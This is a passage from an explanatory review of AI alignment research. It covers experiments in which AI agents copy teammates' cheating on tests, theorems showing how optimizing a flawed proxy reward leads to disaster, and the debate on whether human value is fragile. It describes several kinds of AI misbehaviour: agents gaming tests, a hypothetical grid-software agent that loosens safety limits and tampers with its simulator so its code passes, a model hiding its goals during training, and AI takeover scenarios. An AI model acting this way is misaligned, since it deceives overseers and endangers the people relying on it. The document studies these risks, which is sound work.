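Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No program carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Copying may not explain all of this, because 14 percent of agents in a separate experiment cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail.

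It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first record had been empty. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39 percent of the time. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

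Warnings from honest teammates worked best before anyone had approved the cheat. After Vaid posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82 percent when it showed the cheat marked as accepted.

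## Can an almost correct objective lead to catastrophe?

Experiments can show only what went wrong in the systems tested. Several theorists have tried to prove which flaws in an objective lead to disaster once a system optimizes hard enough. Some prove that a certain flaw always does harm eventually, while others prove the much weaker claim that at least one harmful proxy would pass a certain test. They also use "catastrophe" to mean anything from doing worse than an untrained system to producing the worst possible outcome.

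### Almost any error can cost something

Skalse and colleagues asked in 2022 when one reward function can replace another without risk. They called a proxy *hackable* if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises their answer as essentially every pair of reward functions being hackable.

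Suppose a system can mix its behaviours freely, for example by choosing between them at random, and that the true value is $0.6x+0.4y$ while the proxy is $0.59x+0.41y$. Giving up one unit of $x$ for 1.47 units of $y$ raises the proxy by 0.013 and lowers the true value by 0.012. For any two weighted sums, some trade like this raises one and lowers the other, unless one is a positive multiple of the other or has only zero weights.

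This result shows whether a loss is possible, but not how large it is. The proxy in the example is hackable but nearly harmless. The result is compatible with a flat maximum, which only requires the losses to be small.

### Leaving an attribute out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that omit something people care about. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level, or floor. People want more of every attribute, but raising any attribute uses limited resources, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes and doesn't depend on the others.

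Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its floor. If one of them were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy score, then spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so it couldn't have been at its maximum.

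Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, which is 29 percent below the best. In their simulation, which started with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

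The proof depends on every attribute competing for the same resources. An agent searching for a flat has no reason to prefer a noisy one unless noisy flats are cheaper or closer to work. If providing an omitted attribute takes no resources away from the others, maximizing the proxy need not reduce it.

A loss of 29 percent is not catastrophic, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition to prove a larger one. They require that, for any level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that if the world keeps changing in any one direction, it eventually becomes either impossible or worse than that level. Under this condition, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

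Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example that shows how this happens. People care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and the true value is $x+y$. The limit on resources is

$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

The best state has 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness and beauty can't go below 0, the system ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, and the total falls to −5.7. The system gives up ten units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

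### Worse than the best, or worse than before?

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because it shows only what would happen if the floor were low enough. Suppose the world in his example starts with 2 of each attribute, for a total of 4, and beauty can't go below 0. Optimizing for happiness alone then raises the total to 4.25, so people end up better off even though compactness holds.

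The compactness assumption is too strong because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Neth passes the total value through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so optimizing the proxy still leads to the same corner. But the value now has a lower limit, so compactness fails and the theorem no longer applies.

He suggests two conditions to replace it. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest attainable true value keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Optimizing the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so under this condition it can't reach any of those states. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every attainable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave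 people worse off than they started.

Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting point. It satisfies Actual Balance if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, because the starting state is then worth 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It doesn't satisfy Actual Balance if the world starts with 2 of each.

Neth also defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss*, which is what we have been calling the loss, is the true value of the best state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. *Actual proxy loss* replaces the best state with the present one. In his example, the ideal loss is 2.40 wherever the world starts. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world starts at 3 and 3, and −0.25, a gain, if it starts at 2 and 2. The ideal loss is also the most true value that it would be worth giving up to find and use the true objective instead of the proxy.

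The balance conditions apply to many more cases than compactness does, but they don't measure the size of the loss, because Actual Balance depends only on how people rank the states and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. After Neth applies the S-shaped curve, the best state is worth 0.999 and the proxy's choice is worth 0.986. He calls this "a similar kind of proxy failure", which is true of the ranking. But the curve has flattened the maximum, so the loss is now only 1.3 percent of the best value and the omission is almost harmless.

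Both conditions also describe only where optimization ends. Neth acknowledges that optimizing a proxy may improve matters in the short run, and one remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose uses this by letting people change the proxy as they go. Suppose the world in Neth's example starts with 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty. A proxy that counts only beauty raises the total from 6 to 6.64 if the system gives up happiness only as needed to gain beauty. The two attributes are then equal, and unless people stop the system or change the proxy at that point, it will continue until no happiness is left.

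Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system that wastes no resources will bring some improvement if the proxy contains the attributes where extra resources currently add the most value. Neth objects that people would have to know how much every attribute matters at every stage, and that they use proxies precisely because they don't know this. He thinks it is more realistic to stop when things get worse, though people may not notice in time.

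Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that overoptimization disappears if the system must not change any attribute that the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, as long as the proxy is right about the attributes it includes. But a system can't easily avoid changing attributes that nobody has listed.

### One wrong state is enough

A proxy can account for everything that matters and still be wrong about a few outcomes. Cross and colleagues ask whether developers can rule out disaster by testing how often a proxy is right. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if the expected true value falls to its lowest possible level as optimization increases without limit, whichever optimization method the system uses.

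In the simplest example, a system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Both trains should go straight on. If only one turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

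The proxy is exactly right about three of the four settings, but a system that maximizes it will crash the trains. Its average error is 0.25 and its correlation with the true value is slightly negative, so it isn't yet an almost correct objective. But the number of settings doubles with every switch, so 20 switches have more than a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them can still rank a crash first.

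Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect, a proxy that is wrong about only one state can lead to catastrophe. If people give some states the top score of 1, a catastrophic proxy must also score all of those states below 1, or the system might choose one of them. In the railway example, if both trains going straight were worth 1, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about two of the four settings.

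### A spike too thin to find by sampling

When outcomes vary continuously, no requirement on how often a proxy is right can rule out a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can be within a tolerance $\alpha$ of the true value on all but a share of outcomes smaller than $\beta$, however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

Their construction adds a very thin spike to an otherwise accurate proxy. Suppose outcomes are numbers $x$ between 0 and 1, and the true value of each is $x$. The tolerance is an error of 0.01, which the proxy may exceed on fewer than one outcome in 1,000. Starting from the true values, the construction lowers every score above 0.995 to 0.995 and raises every score below 0.005 to 0.005. No score changes by more than 0.005, so the proxy stays within the tolerance. The construction then adds a spike at the worst outcome, $x=0$, that rises to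 a score of 1 and is only 0.0001 wide. Finally, it adds a thin spike down to 0 somewhere in the middle, because Cross and colleagues require every value function to use the whole scale from 0 to 1.

This proxy is within 0.01 of the truth on all but about three outcomes in 10,000, so it passes the test easily. Its average error is about 0.0001. But it gives the worst outcome its highest score, so unlimited optimization selects that outcome and loses all the value. Checking 1,000 random outcomes would miss both spikes about 74 percent of the time, and a sample of any size could miss a thinner pair.

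None of this contradicts the guarantee that a proxy with a uniform error of at most $\varepsilon$ loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The spike has a tiny average error but a uniform error of 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit its loss. The guarantee also implies that a proxy must be wrong by at least 0.5 about some outcome to lose everything on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers can't determine a proxy's largest error by sampling outcomes unless they also know something about how quickly the error can change from one outcome to the next.

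A spike this thin is also hard to find by random sampling. Only its tip scores above 0.995, and the tip covers about one outcome in two million. Someone who drew outcomes at random and kept the highest-scoring one would usually need more than a million draws to hit it. A system that can work out where the highest score lies, and how to get there, doesn't need to draw at random.

### Every attribute included, but traded off wrongly

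Neth points out that a proxy may also include every attribute but simplify how they combine. Cross and colleagues examine proxies of this kind. Like the true value, these proxies always rise when one attribute improves and the others stay the same, so they can be wrong only about the trade-offs between attributes.

A system that maximizes such a proxy always ends up on the efficient frontier, because a dominated option never gets the highest score. Cross and colleagues prove that the system might end up anywhere on that frontier, since for each point some proxy of this kind ranks it above all the others. The worst case is therefore the point on the frontier that people value least.

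In one example, a restaurant's AI system decides how to spend a fixed budget on ingredients. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals, and one end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction. A proxy can give weight to satisfaction and still be maximized at that end.

The worst possible loss depends on the frontier. On the quarter circle from earlier, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best point is worth 0.721 and the worst is worth 0.4, a loss of 45 percent. Swapping the two weights lost only 7.7 percent. A weighted-sum proxy would get close to the worst point only if it put nearly all its weight on the less important attribute. The theorem allows the trade-offs to be arbitrarily wrong, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that moderately wrong weights usually lose little value.

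Including every attribute also makes the very worst outcome hard to reach. A system could end there only if that outcome were on the efficient frontier, which is impossible if some other outcome is better in every respect. For example, the restaurant's worst outcome might be serving very few meals, all of them bad, and the restaurant could easily do better on both counts. Cross and colleagues accept that the frontier shapes that would allow a complete catastrophe are not very natural.

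### How likely is such a proxy?

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training produces them. They acknowledge this and describe the proxy with the thin spike as "not particularly natural". The same construction could put the spike on the best outcome, where it would do no harm.

To estimate the danger, we would need to know how likely each proxy is to result from the way developers train reward models. One common assumption is that training favours simple functions. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and Cross and colleagues note that choosing the right language can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes. We therefore can't use the assumption to estimate the danger until someone works out which language matches real training.

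The harm a proxy's errors can do depends on their size and how they arise. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 settings, the best is worth 0.9, and the proxy scores 990 of them exactly right. If it gives the other ten random scores between 0 and 1, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one scores above 0.9, in which case the system will choose a wrongly scored setting. Because the wrong scores are random, that setting's expected value is about average, and the chance that the system chooses the worst setting of all is only about one in 1,500. If the ten errors never exceed 0.01, the loss can't exceed 0.02. But someone deliberately trying to do damage would need only one error, which gave the worst setting the highest score.

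Real reward models probably lie between these cases. Nobody designs their errors to cause harm, but the errors aren't random either, since features such as length or flattery can raise many scores at once. Kwa and colleagues' limited search of the Starling reward model found no extreme spike in its scores, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training reliably exploited errors big enough to undo its own gains. Neither these results nor the theorems give the probability of a catastrophe.

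### Rewarding the means as well as the end

Other theorists start from an error that people could easily make and ask how much damage it does. One such error is to reward a means along with its end. For example, a reward model that watches a diner choose a dish for their health might reward the dish itself as well as the health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight error of this kind can be enough to ruin the result.

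The example has three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns nothing. At each step there, it can try to move to an instrumental goal, and it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. It earns $-1$ for each step it spends at the instrumental goal. From there, it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where it earns a large reward $M$ before returning to the common state. People want the highest average reward, so the system should keep cycling through the three states.

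Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, so the system waits 100 steps on average for each chance to move on. The proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of $-1$.

| Behaviour | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 5.00 | −1.00 |

Staying put earns the most proxy reward but is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. The proxy reward for the terminal goal is still 20 times as large, but the system can reach that goal only about once in 100 steps, whereas it can collect the smaller reward at every step. The same error would do no harm if the average wait were shorter than 19 steps.

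An even smaller error would be enough. Staying put becomes the better choice under the proxy as soon as the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward above 0.99. The proxy is then wrong by 1.99 about a single state, when rewards range from −1 to 100. The uniform-error guarantee still holds, since it allows a loss of up to 3.98 and the actual loss is 1.97. The error is small compared with the reward of 100, but the system can rarely collect that reward. Its average reward can only be between −1 and 0.97, so a loss of 1.97 is the largest possible.

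Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for proxies that mix the true reward with the long-run value of being in each state. The system will stay at the instrumental goal forever if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, however small the share of long-run value. With a share of 10 percent, this happens whenever $M$ is more than 900 and the average wait is longer than 30 steps.

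They also show how the standard way of fitting a reward model could produce such a proxy. If people compare single steps and choose between them by where each one leads, the standard method learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward, even with unlimited data. This result depends on a particular model of how people choose, but the mistake has occurred in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward favoured the ladder's top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

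The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a step towards them that is useful but undesirable in itself is easy to repeat. They admit their exact definition of the mistake is probably too narrow for real systems. An agent stuck on a ladder is also easy to notice. They imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute and never builds up to anything longer. Its provider would presumably fix this once someone spotted it, but the therapist might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

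### Why capability matters

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) centres on the argument that an incompetent system can't do much harm with a flawed objective. An untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. An extremely capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might change the world so much that people couldn't live in it. The paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance of these two robots.

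They illustrate it with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does now. Suppose its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing regular simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent could therefore reduce outages by loosening the limits, and alter the simulator so that its code still passes. This would leave the grid open to a disastrous blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

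Their main theorem concerns how much a proxy has to convey about what people want before it is safe to maximize. It assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, and that the system knows its environment and finds the best strategy by the proxy. The number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain is then

$$\text{bits}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,\left(V\log_2\frac{V}{v}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right)$$

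Here $V$ is the safety threshold, and $v$ is roughly the value that results from maximizing an arbitrary reward. The expression in brackets measures how hard it is to tell safe outcomes from the rest. $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. A small $p$ raises the requirement because the proxy has to rank many outcomes correctly, in case the ones at the top turn out to be impossible.

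With a threshold of 0.5 and a $v$ of 0.01, the expression in brackets is 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but not impossible.

Marklund and colleagues think the number of bits required is prohibitive. An outcome in their model is a record of everything the system goes on to observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and they suggest that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula gives the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not a particular one. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about ten bits are enough, and the requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

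A more serious difficulty is that the theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of all the others, so learning that one blackout is bad would give no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known types, where all outcomes of a type have the same value. Now $p$ is the chance of achieving some outcome of a given type. They argue that it may stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if a type is so broad that a capable system is nearly sure to achieve some outcome of that type, such as any future in which the grid keeps running safely, $p$ is close to 1 and the requirement falls to 2.3 bits. The danger of a fixed objective therefore depends largely on how well a reward model generalizes, which the theorem leaves open.

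Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from a mixture of the best strategies available to a system that knows nothing about its environment or what people want, then optimize the proxy with a KL penalty for moving away from that mixture. As long as the strategies in the mixture sometimes differ in value, then however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit does better than the starting mixture at some level of optimization pressure. This is because, as the pressure rises from zero, true value initially changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy over the starting mixture, so even a slightly positive covariance helps at first.

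A larger version of the railway shows both effects. Suppose ten switches give 1,024 settings, with 256 at each of the four true values in the earlier table. The proxy scores every setting correctly except one crash, which it scores at 1. The system starts by choosing settings at random. Optimizing with a KL penalty then shifts its choices towards high scores by the formula given earlier, with pressure $k = 1/\beta$.

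| Pressure $k$ | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At a pressure of 15, the system achieves almost all of the possible gain with a proxy that would be catastrophic under unlimited optimization. Doubling the pressure to 30 reduces the gain by only 0.05, so the maximum is fairly flat here. At 100, almost every choice is the same crash. The proxy score rises with pressure throughout the table, so it can't be used to tell where to stop.

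Goldilocks' Law doesn't help developers find that point. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but they don't prove that a developer's own proxy is suitable, and they don't quantify the gain. Limiting a system's capability also limits the good it can do, so they suggest looking for ways to update the objective while the system is running. Developers of current AI systems usually stop training early and release a model with fixed parameters, which doesn't explicitly maximize any reward when it is used. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such a model will behave as though it does, and nobody has yet proved an answer.

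## Is human value fragile?

The theorems about catastrophic proxies prove that some almost correct objectives lead to disaster, but not that people or AI systems would make mistakes of that kind about human values. The best-known argument that they would comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it are inherited reliably and in detail from human morals and the standards people use to revise them.

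### Yudkowsky's premises

Yudkowsky says that a full defence would take him back through three-quarters of his blog posts, so the essay gives only an outline. It has four premises:

1. Human value has many parts, and a future without certain single parts would be worthless, however much of the rest it kept.
2. These parts come from the particular course of human evolution, so most possible minds lack them.
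3. Valuable things come about because some goal system values them and acts to create them, so a part that drops out won't come back by itself.
4. Some goal system will control the future and pursue its goals extremely hard.

He concludes that the future will be almost worthless unless that system inherits human values in detail. The fourth premise is mostly implicit, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) identifies it in *An Even Deeper Atheism* as a general assumption of Yudkowsky's work.

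Yudkowsky supports the first premise with examples of hypothetical minds. One has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it spends the rest of time replaying a single, highly optimized experience. Another has the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this third mind is possible.

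For the second premise, he considers the objection that any successful mind would need boredom. An efficient agent does need to explore, but only until it finds a good enough option, which it can then repeat forever. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a human peculiarity.

The thesis is narrower than its title suggests. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, and he says that omitting a single value would be fatal only in some cases. *In Praise of Boredom* makes the milder claim that losing just one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove *most* of the future's expected value.

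### Leaving out a value or misjudging its weight

All three minds completely lack some part of human value, rather than giving it slightly too little weight, and this can make an enormous difference.

Suppose a mind divides its time among ten experiences. The best is worth 10 when fresh and the others are worth 9 each, but an experience loses a point for every tenth of the mind's time spent on it. Repeating the best one forever is therefore worth nothing. The table shows what happens if the mind's goals underweight boredom.

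| Weight on boredom | Time spent on the best experience | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14.5% | 8.12 |
| Half the correct weight | 19% | 8.10 |
| A tenth | 55% | 6.30 |
| A twentieth or less | 100% | 0 |

Halving the weight on boredom loses only 0.3 percent of the value, while leaving boredom out loses all of it. Value in this invented case is therefore fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, but it also has a flat maximum. His examples don't show that a system with roughly the right values would do badly.

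He does make the stronger claim elsewhere. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall rapidly. That may well be true of computer code, where changing one byte can delete a whole term. But we can infer little from it about errors that change a weight by a few percent.

### Grace's reply

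Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, objected in 2019 that the examples all imagine someone writing down a description of value and forgetting an item. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. A machine learning system that has seen many faces doesn't make that sort of mistake. What it learns about faces is imperfect, but what it produces usually looks very much like a face. She guessed that learned values would be wrong in the same mild way, and therefore much less destructive than values somebody wrote down.

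She also objected to the assumption that an AI system takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI instead becomes a large part of the world's systems while people can still modify it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Corporations, political movements and, to a small degree, most individuals already have aims that differ from the common good, and laws and social pressure mostly restrain them. Grace was unsure whether imperfect AI would be worse than these existing agents, and thought it might help.

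Grace accepted that slow correction might leave some errors permanently in place. But by then the values might be good enough to produce a wonderful world, though not the best one people could have designed after thousands of years of thought. She considered this an empirical question about the size of different effects, which few people had studied. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she returned to how fragile value is and whether deep learning systems are already fairly good at understanding what people intend.

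### Typical faces and perfect faces

Critics replied that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful optimizer would look for the most facelike image possible. When researchers adjust an image to maximize a neural network's response, they often get noise and odd repeating patterns that no person would recognize. Maximizing a learned idea of a good future might fail in the same way.

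Grace's defenders answered that image generators work well because nobody uses them like that. Both sides have a point, since they are describing different levels of optimization pressure. The faces are reassuring about a system that stays near its training data, but we can infer little from them about one that searches everywhere.

Another reply was that nobody knows how to measure whether a learned value is close to the true one. Two ideas that seem similar to people may be far apart in a neural network, and vice versa. Training also can't settle questions that present behaviour doesn't answer, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people. A system has to extrapolate to answer them, and different ways of extrapolating may fit all the examples equally well. A system's goals also might not be close to human ones at all. If it learned to hide its real goals during training,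 training would no longer correct them, and they could be wrong by any amount.

The comparison with existing institutions also has a weakness. Selfish people and badly run governments do limited damage partly because others have similar power and can resist. No government has eliminated dissent, and no army has ended terrorism. An AI system more powerful than everyone else combined wouldn't face such resistance, even if it had gained its power gradually through steps that each seemed worthwhile. Grace agreed that imperfect values would be a big problem if an AI took over abruptly, but she didn't think it was obvious that they would destroy all value. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how power will be distributed rather than how human value responds to small errors.

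### Would other people's values be any safer?

The best argument Carlsmith finds for the more general claim that small errors are fatal is *extremal Goodhart*. Two sets of values may agree closely on familiar options, but extreme optimization searches a much larger space, where the agreement may not hold. If it doesn't, the best option under one set of values is no better under the other than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth practically nothing.

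He doesn't consider this conclusive, because someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. Kwa and colleagues' theorems provide part of that explanation. In them, the result of extreme selection depends largely on how heavy the tails of the error distribution are. The argument therefore needs a premise about the errors as well as the observation that the values differ slightly.

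Carlsmith's main point is that the argument, as stated, applies to any two sets of values, including those of two people. Some of his friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in a machine that simulates a perfect life. Their ideal futures are worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. They agree on most everyday questions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

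One possible answer is that people would come to agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People have similar genes, bodies and upbringings, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make them agree. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, and two such people would want different futures even if their psychology were identical.

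Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person should distrust everyone else with the future, and even distrust who they might become after reading a book or falling in love. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people, given complete control, would do much better than filling the universe with paperclips, Yudkowsky's standard example of a worthless outcome. He suggests that if differences between people turn out to be less destructive than the argument implies, this is evidence that differences between people and some AI systems might be too.

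Most of his human examples are omissions as well. Negative utilitarians give happiness no weight, and his friends give none to novelty or to contact with reality. He also asks whether classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would find each other's futures worthless. That example involves a small difference rather than an omission, but he offers no evidence that they would.

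Carlsmith also argues that people can live together without sharing the same values because checks and balances keep anyone from gaining absolute power, so we don't have to find out what they would do with it. On this view, much of the alignment problem is about the balance of power. Having many powerful AI systems wouldn't be enough to solve it, because a world divided between AIs that make paperclips and AIs that make staples could still have no place for people. Those who care about good outcomes also need enough power to protect those outcomes.

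A reader commenting on the essay objects to the idea that every powerful newcomer with different values makes things worse for existing people. By that reasoning, population growth would be bad for each of us, since it adds people who don't share our exact values and reduces our share of power. Yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader accepts that AI systems could be different if they were warlike or united against humans.

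### Is a near-best future a narrow target?

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even a future most people would love could fall far short of the best. They set the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99 percent of the ways things could go. They call a future worth more than 0.9 a *eutopia* and one worth more than 0.5 *mostly great*.

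They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little suffering, even among animals. This society could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants wouldn't notice. They might settle one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy, mistreat conscious digital beings, or pursue pleasure when knowledge and friendship matter more. There is often no safe choice, because what is required under one moral view is a catastrophe under another.

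Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw could do so much damage because value may come from multiplying several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. The table compares multiplying ten factors with averaging them, which is the same as adding them with equal weights.

| Ten factors | Value if multiplied | Value if averaged |
|---|---|---|
| All at 99% | 90% | 99% |
| All at 90% | 35% | 90% |
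| All at 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 10% | 91% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 0% | 90% |

A civilization that gets every factor 90 percent right thus keeps about a third of the value if the factors multiply and nine-tenths if they add. The last row shows Yudkowsky's case, in which one missing factor makes all the others worthless.

Errors in the objective reduce value more when the factors are multiplied together, but the maximum is still flat. Suppose each factor falls short of its maximum in proportion to the square of the error, as the second-order formula predicts near a smooth peak. If an error leaves each of ten factors at 90 percent, halving it raises each to 97.5 percent, and their product rises from 35 to 78 percent.

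In their calculation, Moorhouse and MacAskill draw each factor at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034. About 0.6 percent of futures in this model are mostly great by their definition. If value were the average of the same five factors, about 62 percent of futures would be mostly great.

The result also depends on assuming that the factors are independent. If all five always had the same level, perhaps because they all depend on how wise a society is, about 13 percent of futures would be mostly great even if the levels were still multiplied together. Nobody knows how many factors there are, how they combine or how strongly they are correlated, so the model shows how the target could be narrow but can't establish that it is.

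Their other argument is that if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a mostly great future has to put most of the universe's resources to something close to the best use. Such a future would be easier to reach if value leveled off, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible views make it hard to reach.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale defines value in terms of gambles, so readers can test this claim against their own preferences. A reader values a common-sense utopia at more than 0.5 if they think a guaranteed one is better than a 50-50 gamble between extinction and the best feasible future. Many people probably would think so, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious.

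A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. *No Easy Eutopia* considers only futures in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome.

### Three kinds of failure

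People who disagree about whether human value is fragile are often talking about different failures. A future could have only a small fraction of the value it could have had, be worse than the present, or contain no people.

Yudkowsky expects the future to be worth far less than it could be unless human values shape it in detail. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is likely even if humans stay in control and become very rich, unless they deliberately aim for the best future. Grace doubts that small errors in an AI's values would make the future so much worse. But the wonderful world she thinks possible might be worth only a tenth of the best one on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, so her view is compatible with theirs. Carlsmith leaves the question open.

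On the second, Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic than the others, since a universe of paperclips is worse than the present by almost anyone's standards. Grace thinks imperfect AI could improve on the present, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion also allows for enormous improvement. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren, because our own world with all its pain removed might be worth no more than that. Carlsmith thinks it would be catastrophic if a machine took complete control and optimized the universe for its own ends, but he expects many humans in that position would do far better.

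Extinction depends more on power than on the exact shape of human values. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to be so much stronger than people that they would have no reason to bargain and would use human bodies for raw materials. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the broader worry that agents who hold nearly all the power and don't care about people will treat them badly. This could happen even if value isn't fragile, because an AI that got 99 percent of what it wanted from a human-run world might still take over for the last 1 percent if doing so were easy and safe. Grace's reply leaves extinction possible but makes the danger depend on how quickly AI gains power and whether people can still correct it.

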